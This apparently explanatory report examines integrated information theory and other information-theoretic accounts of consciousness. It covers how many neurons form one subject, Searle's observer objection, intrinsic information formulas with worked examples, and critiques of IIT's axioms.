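# Information-Theoretic Theories of Consciousness and How Many Cells Could Form One Self

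## One point of view and billions of cells

Information-theoretic theories of consciousness are attempts to use information to explain which physical systems have experiences and what those experiences are like. The best known is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004. Part of the interest in such theories comes from the puzzle of how a person can seem to have a single point of view when the human body consists of trillions of cells, tens of billions of them nerve cells in the brain. The theories are meant to specify when many cells together support one point of view, and which cells those are.

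A woman watches her brother's face across a table while he talks. She sees the colour of his skin and the shape and movement of his mouth, and she hears his voice as coming from it. She experiences all of this at once, as one scene. In her brain, different groups of nerve cells, some of them centimetres apart, respond to the colour, shape, movement and sound. Nobody has shown that any one cell holds the whole scene. Why, then, does she have one view of her brother rather than many partial ones?

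A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out brief electrical pulses. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical. The cortex is the folded, layered sheet on the outside of the brain, and sight, hearing and speech largely depend on it. The cerebellum is a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, below the cortex, that helps to coordinate movement. According to *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain*, tens of thousands of synapses cover the branches of each pyramidal neuron, the type that makes up about 80 percent of the cortex's neurons.

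### Experience, subject, unity and self

A creature is conscious, or has experience, if there is something it is like to be that creature. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made this phrase standard in 1974. A person tasting coffee has experience, and the cup presumably does not. Much of what the brain does also happens without experience. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* (Ukachoke, 2026) lists monitoring sodium in the blood, controlling the heartbeat and, in the cerebellum, coordinating the muscles in walking. The brain does this work continuously, but people can neither feel it nor report it.

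A subject is whatever has an experience, and with it a point of view. It need not have intelligence, memory or a sense of identity. A self is the "I" that a creature represents itself as being, such as this body, the one who acts, or the person with this past. At least in principle, one can exist without the other. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) use "first-person perspective" only for the place where an experience arises, so someone who reports an experience of having no self, or several, still has such a perspective. Information-theoretic accounts are primarily about subjects, even when they use the word "self".

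Unity is harder to define, because the word covers several different things. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, start with the unity of an object. The woman sees a colour and a shape and hears a sound, and experiences all three as belonging to her brother. If her shoulder also aches, the ache does not belong to the brother, but she still has it together with the sight of him. Saying that the two go together because both are hers explains nothing, since that is true by definition. Phenomenal unity, as Bayne and Chalmers call it, is a stronger condition. There is something it is like to see the brother and something it is like to feel the ache, and there is also something it is like to have both at once, in a single experience that includes the two. They suspect, without claiming to prove it, that all the experiences a subject has at one time must be joined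 in this way. The philosopher Susan Hurley took seriously the possibility that two experiences might each be joined to a third but not to each other.

Phenomenal unity also differs from being able to use or report everything together, as an experiment by George Sperling in 1960 illustrates. Sperling flashed a grid of twelve letters, in three rows of four, for 250 milliseconds, then played a tone that marked the row to report. Viewers named on average 3.3 of the four letters in whichever row the tone marked, so they had access to each row. When asked to report the whole grid, they named 4.5 of the twelve letters. Bayne and Chalmers favour the reading that viewers saw the grid as one scene and could access any row, but not all the rows together. Bayne and Chalmers also allow that reporting might itself destroy the access. Laboratory evidence about consciousness consists largely of reports,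 so a failure to report things jointly is weak evidence that the subject did not experience them jointly.

### The view that many neurons make one subject

Most researchers who have an opinion on the matter think one conscious subject arises from the joint activity of many neurons. This report calls this the consensus view.

Its supporters would argue roughly as follows. Decades of research have found no single seat of consciousness. According to *The Mind–Matter Dichotomy*, this failure led the psychologist Bernard Baars to propose a brain-wide workspace in the 1980s. Studies of brain damage, brain imaging and recordings from cells all link even simple conscious tasks to widely scattered regions. Wholes also often have properties that their parts lack. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives the example of a body of water, which can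 form a vortex that nobody could infer from a description of single molecules. Similarly, coordinated groups of neurons across the cortex would support perceptions and actions that no single neuron could.

The analogy covers coherent behaviour and thinking, and the review itself describes the direct evidence for such coordinated groups as only correlative. The analogy does not show that these groups also have one experience.

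In *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*, Sevush reports that "by most accounts" the mind corresponds to the integrated activity of large populations of neurons spread over many regions. Sevush cites the neuroscientists Roger Sperry, Antonio Damasio, Gerald Edelman and Tononi as holding this view. In Sevush's summary, the activity of any one neuron matches "merely a fragment of the total conscious experience", and the whole emerges only when the fragments come together. Sevush, then in the psychiatry and neurology departments of the University of Miami, rejects the view and holds that individual neurons are each conscious.

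The agreement is about scale and little else. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many theories trace consciousness to the activity of neural populations, but that after about thirty years of work researchers still dispute whether the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is part of its basis. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. It also cites a survey of experiments, which found that only 15 percent ended up challenging a theory and only 7 percent set out to test more than one.

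No one has tested the point about scale very directly either. Most studies use scanners or scalp electrodes, which register large numbers of neurons together. These instruments can show that a population is active when someone sees a face, but not that a smaller one would be insufficient. A second difficulty, which Stockart and colleagues stress, is that activity that differs between seen and unseen pictures may belong to the lead-up to the experience or to the report that follows it. A region can therefore be involved in a conscious task without being part of the physical basis of the experience.

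### Binding

Writers on the unity of consciousness often conflate three questions, about binding, boundaries and combination. The binding question asks how separate features are joined in one experience. In vision science it began as a question about keeping track of features. Yu and Lau (2023), in *The Binding Problem 2.0*, ask how the brain keeps each feature with the right object when it encodes several objects. For example, someone looking at a red square and a blue circle must not see a red circle and a blue square, although both pairs have the same four features.

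Bayne and Chalmers, following the philosopher Antti Revonsuo, separate two problems. The engineering problem is how the brain combines separately processed colour and shape so that a person can say "red square" or reach for the square. The other problem is why the person experiences the colour and shape as one thing. A complete solution to the engineering problem could leave the other completely unsolved.

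Researchers still disagree about the engineering problem of how the brain binds features together. One long-standing proposal was that neurons mark features as belonging together by firing in synchrony. In *Solving the binding problem* (2023), Roelfsema argues that the neurons only need to raise their firing rates. Scholte and de Haan, in *Beyond binding* (2025), challenge the assumption behind the problem, that separate modules of the visual cortex handle colour, movement and so on. Roelfsema and Thomas Serre objected, and the dispute continued with a reply in March 2026. If Scholte and de Haan are right, the brain has less to bind together than textbooks suggest. One could still ask why the result is an experience, and why the sight of the brother and the ache in the shoulder occur in the same one.

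### Boundaries

The boundary question is why the subject includes these cells and no others. The woman's experience depends on neurons in her cortex. It does not seem to include the work of her cerebellum, or anything in her brother's brain, although signals pass between all of these. According to Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked in 1951 why, in the series of cell, organ, human body and state, unitary consciousness appears at the level of the body. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg was the first to treat the question in detail, in 1998.

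The skull, though an obvious candidate, does not explain where one subject's experience ends. It also encloses the cerebellum, which seems to contribute little to consciousness, and a layer of bone is no reason for an experience to stop. Nor does the skull explain why one brain does not contain many small subjects.

An answer to the binding question can make the boundary question harder. If experiences join wherever cells exchange information, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out, there is no natural place for the joining to stop. Neurons affect muscles, muscles move the air, and the air moves another person's eardrums, so everything ends up in one experience. The natural fix is to put the boundary where the links become weak, but the result depends on how weak they must be. Suppose two groups of neurons have links of strength 9 within each group, 6 between the groups, and 2 to everything else.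 If a subject ends wherever the strength falls below 5, the two groups form one subject, but if the limit is 7, they form two. Nothing in the brain favors 5 over 7, and since a real brain has stronger and weaker links at every scale, the same problem arises within each group. A good answer would need a limit that isn't arbitrary.

### Combination

The combination question is how a large mind could be made of many small ones. It arises only for someone who thinks the parts have experiences of their own. The philosopher William Seager named it in 1995, but the classic argument comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James was arguing against the "mind-dust" theory, in which every atom carries a speck of consciousness and the specks fuse into minds like ours.

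James argues that in every combination we know of, the units have a joint effect on something other than themselves. Many muscle fibres can produce one pull, but only because they all pull on one tendon. Without the tendon, each would contract as hard as before, but there would be no joint result. Likewise, a hundred feelings, however closely packed, would each remain the feeling it was, ignorant of the others. If a feeling belonging to the whole group did appear, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, "a totally new fact", which nobody could deduce from the hundred. James also imagines twelve men who each think hard about one word of a twelve-word sentence. He holds that neither any of the men nor the group would be conscious of the whole sentence, because "the private minds do not agglomerate into a higher compound mind."

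James compares combining thoughts to adding squares: 2² + 3² is 13, while (2 + 3)² is 25. Likewise, a thought of *a* alongside a thought of *b* is not a thought of *a* and *b* together, because neither thought includes what the other is about. Another argument comes from brain injury. Cutting the pathways from the hearing areas to the rest of the cortex separates the words a person hears from the rest of that person's ideas. If specks of feeling could fuse by themselves, the cut should not matter, because they could still join across the gap.

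Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, finds two arguments in these passages. (Panpsychism is the view that the fundamental constituents of matter have experiences.) The weaker argument rests on James's general claim that an aggregate exists only for a bystander who takes it as one thing. James gives little support for this claim, and most philosophers think that a molecule exists whether or not anyone looks. The stronger argument does not need the claim. For any group of subjects, it seems conceivable that they exist with all their experiences and that no further subject exists. If what is conceivable in this way is possible, then the small subjects never guarantee the large one. The step from conceivable to possible is disputable, but panpsychists often rely on it in arguing against materialism, so they can hardly reject it here.

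James's objection weakens the consensus view less than one might expect, because it is about adding up feelings, and a supporter of that view can deny that single neurons have any. James's own alternative is rather close to the consensus view. He suggests that when thousands of air pulses a second produce one steady musical tone, their effects merge among nerve cells before there is any feeling, and the tone corresponds to one large brain process as a whole. The objection does apply in full to any theory that builds consciousness out of parts that are already conscious. *Scaling up from sentience* (2025) describes two options, one large pattern across many neurons or a sum of small modules that can each produce an experience alone, and the objection is a problem for the second.

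The consensus view also faces a combination problem. Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that every theory has to explain how the elements of a mind form one mind. James's remark about bystanders is useful here even to those who reject it as a general truth. Water, the supporters' favourite example, is for James just the old atoms in a new position, and its new properties are their joint effects on other things, such as our sense organs. A vortex may not need an onlooker, but an experience certainly cannot depend on one, since it exists for its own subject. Supporters of the consensus view therefore have to explain what makes the firing of many neurons one process in its own right, rather than a collection that neuroscientists find convenient to describe as one.

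### Why information looked like a bridge

Information seemed to help with this for two reasons. One is that it can come in amounts, as consciousness apparently does, fading under anaesthesia and returning on waking. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, argue that a computational theory of consciousness should supply a graded measure for comparing different systems, or the same system at different times. They point to surgery, where about one patient in a thousand has some awareness under anaesthesia. To prevent this, anaesthetists often use a monitor that turns the brain's electrical activity into a score from 0 to 100, and aim for 40 to 60. Its makers arrived at the scale by fitting data, with no theory behind it, so it gives no guidance about a slug or a computer, as a measure that followed from a theory might.

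The other reason is that information belongs to an arrangement, not to any one part of it. Ukachoke defines information as the pattern of its carrier in space and time. The information on a printed page is the pattern of the dots. No single dot contains a piece of the argument, and the same dots in another order would carry different information. Similarly, in James's example of twelve men, the order of the words makes them a sentence, and no single man holds that order. If experience goes with a pattern of this kind, no single cell has to hold the whole of the brother's face and voice.

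Patterns are easy to find, though, and numbers are easy to compute from them. Fekete and colleagues show that the boundary question also arises for measures of consciousness. A measure that counts a brain as conscious will tend to also count many parts of that brain, the brain plus some irrelevant attachment, and a group of people who are each already conscious. They conclude that a usable measure must capture properties that a system has regardless of who describes it.

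## What information is, and whether it needs an observer

Whether information can be a property of a system regardless of who describes it depends on what "information" means. Ukachoke defines it as the pattern of a carrier but does not quantify it. Most scientific measures start instead from the work of Claude Shannon, an engineer who in 1948 wanted to know how much a communication channel could carry. He deliberately left meaning out, because the engineering problem was to transmit whichever message the sender picked from a set of possible messages.

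### Shannon's measure

Shannon information is a reduction of uncertainty about which of several possible states holds. Its average amount for a source, the entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each state and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin has two states with p = ½, so H = −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. A fair die has six equally likely states and an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.59 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone could usually guess the result.

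Mutual information measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another: MI = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B), where H is entropy. Suppose two units, A and B, are each on half the time and always match. Each has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, since the units are either both on or both off, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the units were independent, the pair would have four equally likely states and 2 bits of entropy, so the mutual information would be 0.

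Mutual information is a poor measure of whether one thing affects another. Two lamps on the same switch always match, but neither affects the other. Mutual information also depends on how often each state occurs. If B copies A, and A is on 99 percent of the time, their mutual information falls to 0.08 bits, although the connection has not changed. Tononi addressed both problems in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) by replacing A's activity with random noise, in which every pattern is equally likely, and measuring how much information about the noise reaches B. This gives 1 bit for the copying unit, however often A is normally on, and 0 for the lamps.

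### The photodiode

In the same paper, Tononi imagined a person in front of a blank screen who says "light" when it turns on and "dark" when it turns off. A photodiode, a simple light sensor, faces the same screen and beeps when the screen is on. Both can tell light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything.

Tononi's explanation begins with the number of alternatives. The photodiode has two states, so entering one rules out the other, which is 1 bit. The person could have entered a different state for every frame of every film that anyone has made or could make. Seeing light rules all of these out, whether or not the person thinks about them. This seemed relevant to Tononi because an experience of light differs from an experience of red or of a brother's face, as well as from darkness. A device with two states cannot register those other differences, so it is hard to see what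 would make its state one of light in particular.

A 2008 post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities objected that every conscious state would contain infinite information, because the person might instead have seen a picture of one grain of sand, or two, and so on without end. But the information is finite if one counts the viewer's possible states rather than the possible pictures. Nobody can tell 10,000 grains from 10,001 at a glance, and a brain made of n on-off units has at most 2ⁿ states, so it can hold at most n bits.

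Tononi himself raised a more serious problem. A camera sensor with a million on-off photodiodes can hold a million bits of information, but few people think it is conscious. He concluded that to be conscious, a system needs many possible states and must also work as a whole, which he calls integration.

Chalmers (1995) had earlier proposed a more general link, that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. He suggested this as a new basic principle because he thought that no purely physical account could solve the hard problem of consciousness, which is why brain processes come with any experience. He distinguished it from the easy problems, which concern what the brain does, such as how it distinguishes stimuli or produces reports. As an example of the two aspects, people experience orange as lying between red and yellow, and the brain states involved in seeing these colours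 should stand in a matching order. On his proposal, the two orders are aspects of a single information structure. He presented the idea as speculative and left open whether all information has an experiential aspect. If it does, something as simple as a thermostat might have a very simple experience.

The principle does not explain why information should have this second aspect. It treats the connection as basic, much as physicists treat electric charge as basic. It also assumes that a brain or a thermostat contains definite information regardless of the observer.

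### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle denied this in January 2013, when he reviewed a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a collaborator of Tononi's. Searle restated the argument in an exchange of letters with the two in The New York Review of Books. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Information exists only in someone's conscious thoughts, or relative to someone who interprets a physical system as carrying it.
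2. Thinking and interpreting in this sense both require consciousness.
3. So an explanation of consciousness in terms of information assumes what it is meant to explain.

Searle distinguishes things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that exist only because people treat them in a certain way, such as money. He puts the information in a computer in the second group. The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) includes another of his examples, a mercury thermometer. The mercury knows nothing about temperature, but people can learn the temperature from how it expands.

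The first premise is true of meaning, since nothing in the mercury makes a certain height stand for 20 degrees. But Shannon's measure leaves meaning out. The height of the mercury varies with the temperature whether or not anyone looks, as the number of rings in a tree varies with its age. A reviewer of Searle's book *Consciousness and Language* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, as Searle uses the word, tree rings contain information only if a thinker can read it. With that usage, Searle's conclusion is true by definition, and it doesn't show that the physical relations themselves depend on anyone.

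A better version of the objection is that Shannon's formula gives a number only after someone decides what counts as a state and how probable each state is. This is easy for a telephone line, because people designed it and know what the signals are. But a neuroscientist could describe the brain, which nobody designed, in terms of molecules, cells or whole regions, over milliseconds or seconds. If the amount of information depends on this choice, it seems to depend on the neuroscientist.

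Koch and Tononi replied that they agree with Searle about Shannon information, and that they also start from the fact that consciousness exists independently of observers. Their integrated information is a different notion, which they describe as "differences that make a difference" to a system from its own intrinsic perspective. Searle pointed out that Tononi had written in 2008 that a photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". He argued that a photodiode by itself knows nothing, and neither do smartphones or protons. This argument mostly repeats his first premise, since Tononi does not claim that a photodiode knows about light. But Koch and Tononi still have to define information without an interpreter.

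### Intrinsic information

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) base their definition of information on intrinsicality, one of the five properties, or axioms, that they think hold of every experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) describes this property as an experience existing for itself. If someone wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, the experience exists for that person, not for anything else. The matching physical requirement, or postulate, is that whatever supports the experience must "take and make a difference" within itself.

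The formula therefore counts only the effects of the system's units on one another and treats everything outside the system as a fixed background. It applies to the system's current state, whereas entropy is an average over states. It also gives every possible starting state the same weight, regardless of how often anyone has observed it.

Suppose a system is in some state now. Its intrinsic effect information about a possible next state is

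ii_e = p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) / p(next) ]

Here p(next | now) is the probability that the present state leads to that next state. To find p(next), one imagines setting the system to each of its possible states in turn, and takes the average probability of reaching the next state. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above this average, and the factor in front reduces the result if the outcome is uncertain. The system's effect is the next state for which ii_e is highest. On the cause side, the formula is

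ii_c = p(past | now) × log₂ [ p(now | past) / p(now) ]

where p(past | now) is the probability that the system came from a given past state, if all past states were equally likely to begin with, and p(now) is again an equal average. The unit is the ibit.

Under these rules, a simple photodiode has zero intrinsic information if its state depends only on the screen. Its present state then has no influence on its next state, so p(next | now) equals p(next) and the logarithm is 0. An outsider can still learn 1 bit about the screen from the photodiode.

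In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) calculated ii_e and ii_c for simulated systems of four connected on-off units, which have 2⁴ = 16 possible states. In the first version, each unit follows a different rule and never deviates from it. The present state leads to one next state with certainty, while the probability of reaching that next state, averaged over all possible present states, is 1/16. So ii_e = 1 × log₂ 16 = 4. The system could also have come from only one past state, so ii_c is 4 as well.

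In the second version one unit is noisy, and goes into the state its rule dictates with probability 0.6 and into the opposite state with probability 0.4. The most likely next state now has probability 0.6 and the average is still 1/16, so ii_e = 0.6 × log₂ 9.6, which is about 1.96. Marshall and colleagues give 1.95 for both cause and effect. Shannon's measure falls much less. With all starting states equally likely, the mutual information between the present and the next state drops only from 4 bits to about 3.03. Shannon's measure still reflects that most of the 16 next states are impossible, whereas intrinsic information depends on a single next state and is multiplied by that state's probability.

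In the third version all the units are reliable, but two follow the same rule. Those two always end up in the same state, so the system can reach only 8 of its 16 states, each from two starting points. The effect is still certain, but its average probability has risen to 1/8, which gives ii_e = log₂ 8 = 3. On the cause side, either of two past states could have led to the present one, so p(past | now) is ½ and ii_c = ½ × log₂ 8 = 1.5.

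Under this definition, adding a cell to a system can lower its intrinsic information, which bears directly on how many cells could form one subject. For example, three reliable units with different rules would have an intrinsic information of 3, more than the four units with one noisy member.

### Does the observer come back?

Albantakis and colleagues say that something exists physically if it can take and make a difference "as judged by a conscious observer/manipulator". The mention of an observer need not be a concession to Searle. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, it can be a fact about two neurons that one would fire if the other did. An experimenter has to intervene to find this out, but the intervention doesn't create the connection.

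The equal weighting is harder to defend in this way. p(next | now) describes what the system would do from its present state, but p(next) averages equally over starting states, and no real system passes through them equally often. Many neurons, for example, are silent most of the time. The argument for equal weights is that they favour no state over another, whereas observed frequencies depend on the surroundings and on who did the recording. That seems right within limits, since two scientists who agree on the list of states will get the same number, whatever their opinions about the system.

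But scientists first have to agree on the list of possible states. For example, if a single cell reliably stays in whatever state it is in, and its states are silent and firing, its intrinsic information is log₂ 2 = 1. If the scientists divide firing into weak and strong, and the cell reliably stays in each of these too, its intrinsic information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, even though the cell hasn't changed. Philosophers have long known this problem with giving all possibilities equal probability, since the result depends on how the possibilities are divided.

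Supporters of IIT answer that the right units and states are those for which integrated information is highest. If this works, no observer has to choose them, but it relies on the further principle that "what exists is what exists the most", which intrinsicality alone does not imply. Someone could accept that experience exists for itself and still doubt that maximum integrated information determines which cells have it.

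Mayner, Marshall and Tononi changed the definition in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (April 2026), for a reason surprisingly close to Searle's complaint. They consider a single unit that always keeps its state. An experimenter can switch it on, then off, and see that it copies its state each time. But if the unit is on and nobody interferes, it will stay on. Its only alternatives are the ones the experimenter supplies, so it cannot make a difference to itself.

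Mayner and colleagues therefore rename the old quantity intrinsic specification and add a second one, intrinsic differentiation. On the effect side, intrinsic differentiation is −log₂ p(next | now), which is 0 if the next state is certain and grows as that state becomes less likely. They now define intrinsic information as the smaller of the two quantities, and the system gets the lower of its cause and effect values. A single unit has the most intrinsic information when it is moderately reliable. By their formula, the peak is about 0.43 ibits, reached when the unit keeps its state roughly 74 percent of the time.

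The new formula reverses the ranking of the four-unit systems. The fully reliable system falls from 4 to 0 because its next state is certain. So does the system in which two units follow the same rule. The noisy system now comes first. Its value is its intrinsic differentiation, −log₂ 0.6 or about 0.74, because that is less than its specification of 1.96. Mayner and colleagues add that a system can also get its alternatives from how small-scale states group into larger ones, even if the small-scale behaviour is nearly deterministic.

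The revision removes some, but not all, of the alternatives that existed only for the experimenter. Some remain because intrinsic specification still averages equally over every starting state, including states that the system would reach only if someone put it there.

The change also matters for an objection in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019). If integrated information is an observer-independent property and identical to the level of consciousness, one formula should fit the axioms better than any other, and it should give a definite answer in every case. The paper describes three ways in which the version of that time failed this test. Supporters of IIT have since argued that only one measure of the difference between two probability distributions satisfies their postulates. Mayner and colleagues keep that measure, yet the intrinsic information calculated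 for the same system has gone from 4 to 0 in three years under the same five axioms. This does not show that information depends on an observer, since physicists have also revised their formulas for things that exist independently of them. But the axioms clearly leave theorists more freedom than the claim of a unique measure implies.

### Why would it feel like anything?

Searle's deepest objection, as he called it, would remain even if Koch and Tononi could define integrated information so that a system's physics alone, without an observer, determined how much it had. He asks why it should then feel like something to be that system.

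The philosopher Garrett Mindt developed this into a more careful argument. Mindt (2019), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, thinks that Searle's original objection fails, because it is aimed at Shannon's notion of information and IIT uses a causal one. But the causal notion has a problem of its own. It consists of structure, meaning how the parts are arranged in space and time, and dynamics, meaning how they change one another. Mindt then adapts an argument from Chalmers and the philosopher Joseph Levine:

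1. IIT explains at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So IIT cannot explain consciousness.

Mindt compares this with water. Once someone knows that water is H₂O and how the molecules behave, nothing is left to explain about why it boils or freezes. But someone could know every transition probability of the four-unit system and follow every step from 4 to 1.96 without learning whether the system feels anything, or why it should. Mindt also argues that a true identity should work in both directions. Supporters of IIT derive physical requirements from features of experience, but nobody given only the physical requirements would arrive at experience. An earlier version of the argument, *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory* (2017), extends the criticism to every theory that explains consciousness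 in terms of information.

Successful predictions would not necessarily show that IIT is right. Mindt borrows an example from Michael Cerullo, who invented a mock theory in which consciousness is information circulating in feedback loops. Like IIT, it predicts that cutting the connections between two halves of a brain can produce two separate consciousnesses. Observing this would therefore give no reason to prefer IIT to the mock theory, let alone to identify integrated information with experience.

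The second premise is the controversial one. Mindt claims only a gap in knowledge, meaning that we cannot work out the facts about experience from the physical facts. A materialist can accept this and say that the gap exists because we have two very different ways of thinking about one thing. Albantakis and colleagues do not try to derive experience from physics. They start with experience and propose the identity as an "inference to a good explanation". This is reasonable, but it makes the case for the identity depend on how much it explains. People accept that water is H₂O because this explains a great deal about water. The intrinsic information of four simulated units explains nothing yet about how anything feels, so the support has to come from other parts of the theory and from evidence about brains.

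By 2021 Mindt had moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Tononi works, and changed his mind. In *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* (Mindt, 2021), he argues that Chalmers's argument covers only extrinsic structure and dynamics, the kind that an outsider could record by mapping every atom in someone's body. He thinks intrinsic structure and dynamics, which concern what a system does to itself, might explain experience. He also draws on work in complexity science, according to which a relation between an organism and its surroundings has meaning for the organism if it helps the organism keep existing.

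That work gives a sense in which food matters to a bacterium and not to a stone, but it doesn't follow that the bacterium feels hungry. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic information has a similar weakness. Every number in the formulas for intrinsic information comes from a table of transition probabilities, which an outside experimenter could in principle fill in. "Intrinsic" means that the effects counted are those of the system on itself. These are still facts about structure and dynamics, so Mindt's earlier argument applies to them too, unless there is a reason why a system's effects on itself should be felt when its effects on other things are not.

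## Integration: measuring how far a whole exceeds its parts

A system can have a lot of intrinsic information even if its units don't affect one another. For example, a million switches that each reliably stay as they are, without affecting the others, have a million ibits by the 2023 formula, because their present state fixes their next state with certainty. But the switches don't form one system, just as the photodiodes in a camera sensor don't. Supporters of IIT therefore also require integration. A system is integrated only if every possible cut through it reduces its power over itself.

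### From the dynamic core to IIT 4.0

In 1998 Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed the dynamic core hypothesis, which *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) treats as the starting point of IIT. Tononi and Edelman argued that every conscious experience is integrated, in that a person has it as a whole, and differentiated, in that it is one of a vast number the person could have had. They expected the brain activity behind an experience to have both properties, and proposed a measure of the combination called dynamical complexity, which is high when a network's parts behave differently from one another but still act together. They did not specify what would be enough to make a system conscious.

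Tononi went further in 2004, proposing in *An information integration theory of consciousness* that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information. He measured that capacity by Φ, which he and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns had defined in 2003. To calculate Φ, one divides the system into two parts, A and B, uses random noise to measure how much information passes in each direction, and adds the two amounts. The total depends on where the division falls, so one finds the division with the lowest total relative to the capacity of its smaller part. Tononi called this the "weakest link", and Φ is the total across it. For two units that copy each other, Φ is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. No photodiode in a camera sensor affects another, so the sensor's Φ is 0, and the camera would work just as well if the sensor were cut into a million pieces.

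Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented IIT 3.0 in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. The theory starts from axioms about experience and turns them into postulates about physical mechanisms. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* lists IIT 3.0's axioms as intrinsic existence, composition, information, integration and exclusion. In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues made the existence of experience a separate starting point, the "zeroth" axiom. They use φ_s to find which units form a subject and Φ to measure how much experience that subject has.

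| Property | Axiom: what holds of every experience | Postulate: what must hold of its physical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something rather than nothing | Its units can affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | It has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this particular experience | Its present state picks out one cause state and one effect state |
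| Integration | It is one whole, not several separate experiences | It picks out those states as a whole, which no division into parts can replace |
| Exclusion | It is this whole, with no more and no less in it | It is one definite set of units, the one with the highest φ_s among those that overlap |
| Composition | It contains distinct things that stand in relations | Groups of its units have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

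### The argument from unity

The argument for requiring integration has three premises:

1. Every experience is one whole.
2. Whatever physically supports an experience must be one whole in a corresponding way.
3. A physical system is one whole only if no cut leaves its power over itself intact.

It follows that whatever supports an experience must be a system that any cut would disrupt. To answer William James, supporters of the consensus view need a reason to treat the firing of many neurons as one process even if nobody describes it that way, and this would give them one.

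### Is every experience one whole?

Someone who sees a room sees its left and right halves in a single experience. Albantakis and colleagues argue that nobody can coherently deny that experience is unitary in this sense, because anyone who tries to imagine a non-unitary experience ends up imagining two unitary ones.

Tim Bayne criticised IIT's axioms in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018). According to the introduction to a symposium on the paper at The Brains Blog, he holds that an axiom should strike everyone as obvious and essential, and should limit what a theory of consciousness can look like. He argues that each of IIT's axioms fails at least one of these requirements. On integration, he thinks it conceivable that one organism has several centres of consciousness, and he doubts that introspection can show whether hearing a tone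 and feeling a pain in the foot belong to one experience. This is consistent with his earlier work with Chalmers on the unity of consciousness, in which they only suspected that all of a subject's experiences are joined.

The reply that a divided experience would really be two experiences deals with the case of several centres, but it makes the axiom true because of how we count experiences. We then can't use the axiom to decide whether the person with the tone and the sore foot has one experience or two, and so we can't use it to decide how many wholes to look for in that person's brain. The reply also assumes that experiences form either one whole or a set of separate wholes. Susan Hurley took seriously a case that is neither, in which two experiences are each joined to a third but not to each other. If such a case is possible, the axiom is false.

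The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch defends the axioms in the symposium. She suggests that they only need to seem self-evident to someone who attends to their own experience, so it doesn't matter if a philosopher rejects one for theoretical reasons. People can also misjudge their own experience, so supporters of IIT need a reason to trust their judgement over that of others. Mørch thinks brain research could provide one. If a postulate holds up in people who can tell us what they experience, this supports the matching axiom. The axiom in turn helps justify applying the postulate to patients who cannot respond, or to animals very unlike us.

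This is a sensible way to use the axioms, but it makes them more like hypotheses. Colin Klein, another philosopher in the symposium, compares them to Euclid's postulates, which seemed obviously true of physical space until mathematicians found consistent alternatives and physicists found that one of these describes our universe better. Klein suggests treating IIT's axioms as the definition of a class of models, then asking how closely any brain resembles one of those models. He thinks linking the models to brain data has always been IIT's weak point.

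Bayne would rather start from features that tend to occur together, as scientists do with natural kinds, and look for the mechanism that explains why. That mechanism could turn out to be integrated information, but the axiom of unity would no longer be the reason for thinking so.

### Must the physical basis be one whole too?

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, start from experience because, they write, it may be almost impossible to get experience out of a description of the brain. They identify the essential properties of experience and ask what kind of physical mechanism could account for them.

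We cannot deduce the physical basis of an experience from the experience itself, because the two do not generally share properties. Seeing red does not require red neurons, and experiencing a large room does not require a large brain. Albantakis and colleagues argue that a theory must still explain unity in physical terms because, unlike redness or size, it belongs to every possible experience. They describe the postulates as inferences to a good explanation, by which they mean one that covers many facts in a unified and precise way, is simple and consistent, fits with what we already know, and makes testable predictions.

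The premise is reasonable because an experience cannot get its unity from an onlooker, and mutual dependence among the parts is at least a kind of unity that needs no onlooker. One could object that many things are unified without their parts affecting one another, such as a photograph, whose grains of pigment have no influence on each other. But a photograph is one picture for the people who look at it. Someone who rejects the premise should be able to name another kind of unity that needs no onlooker.

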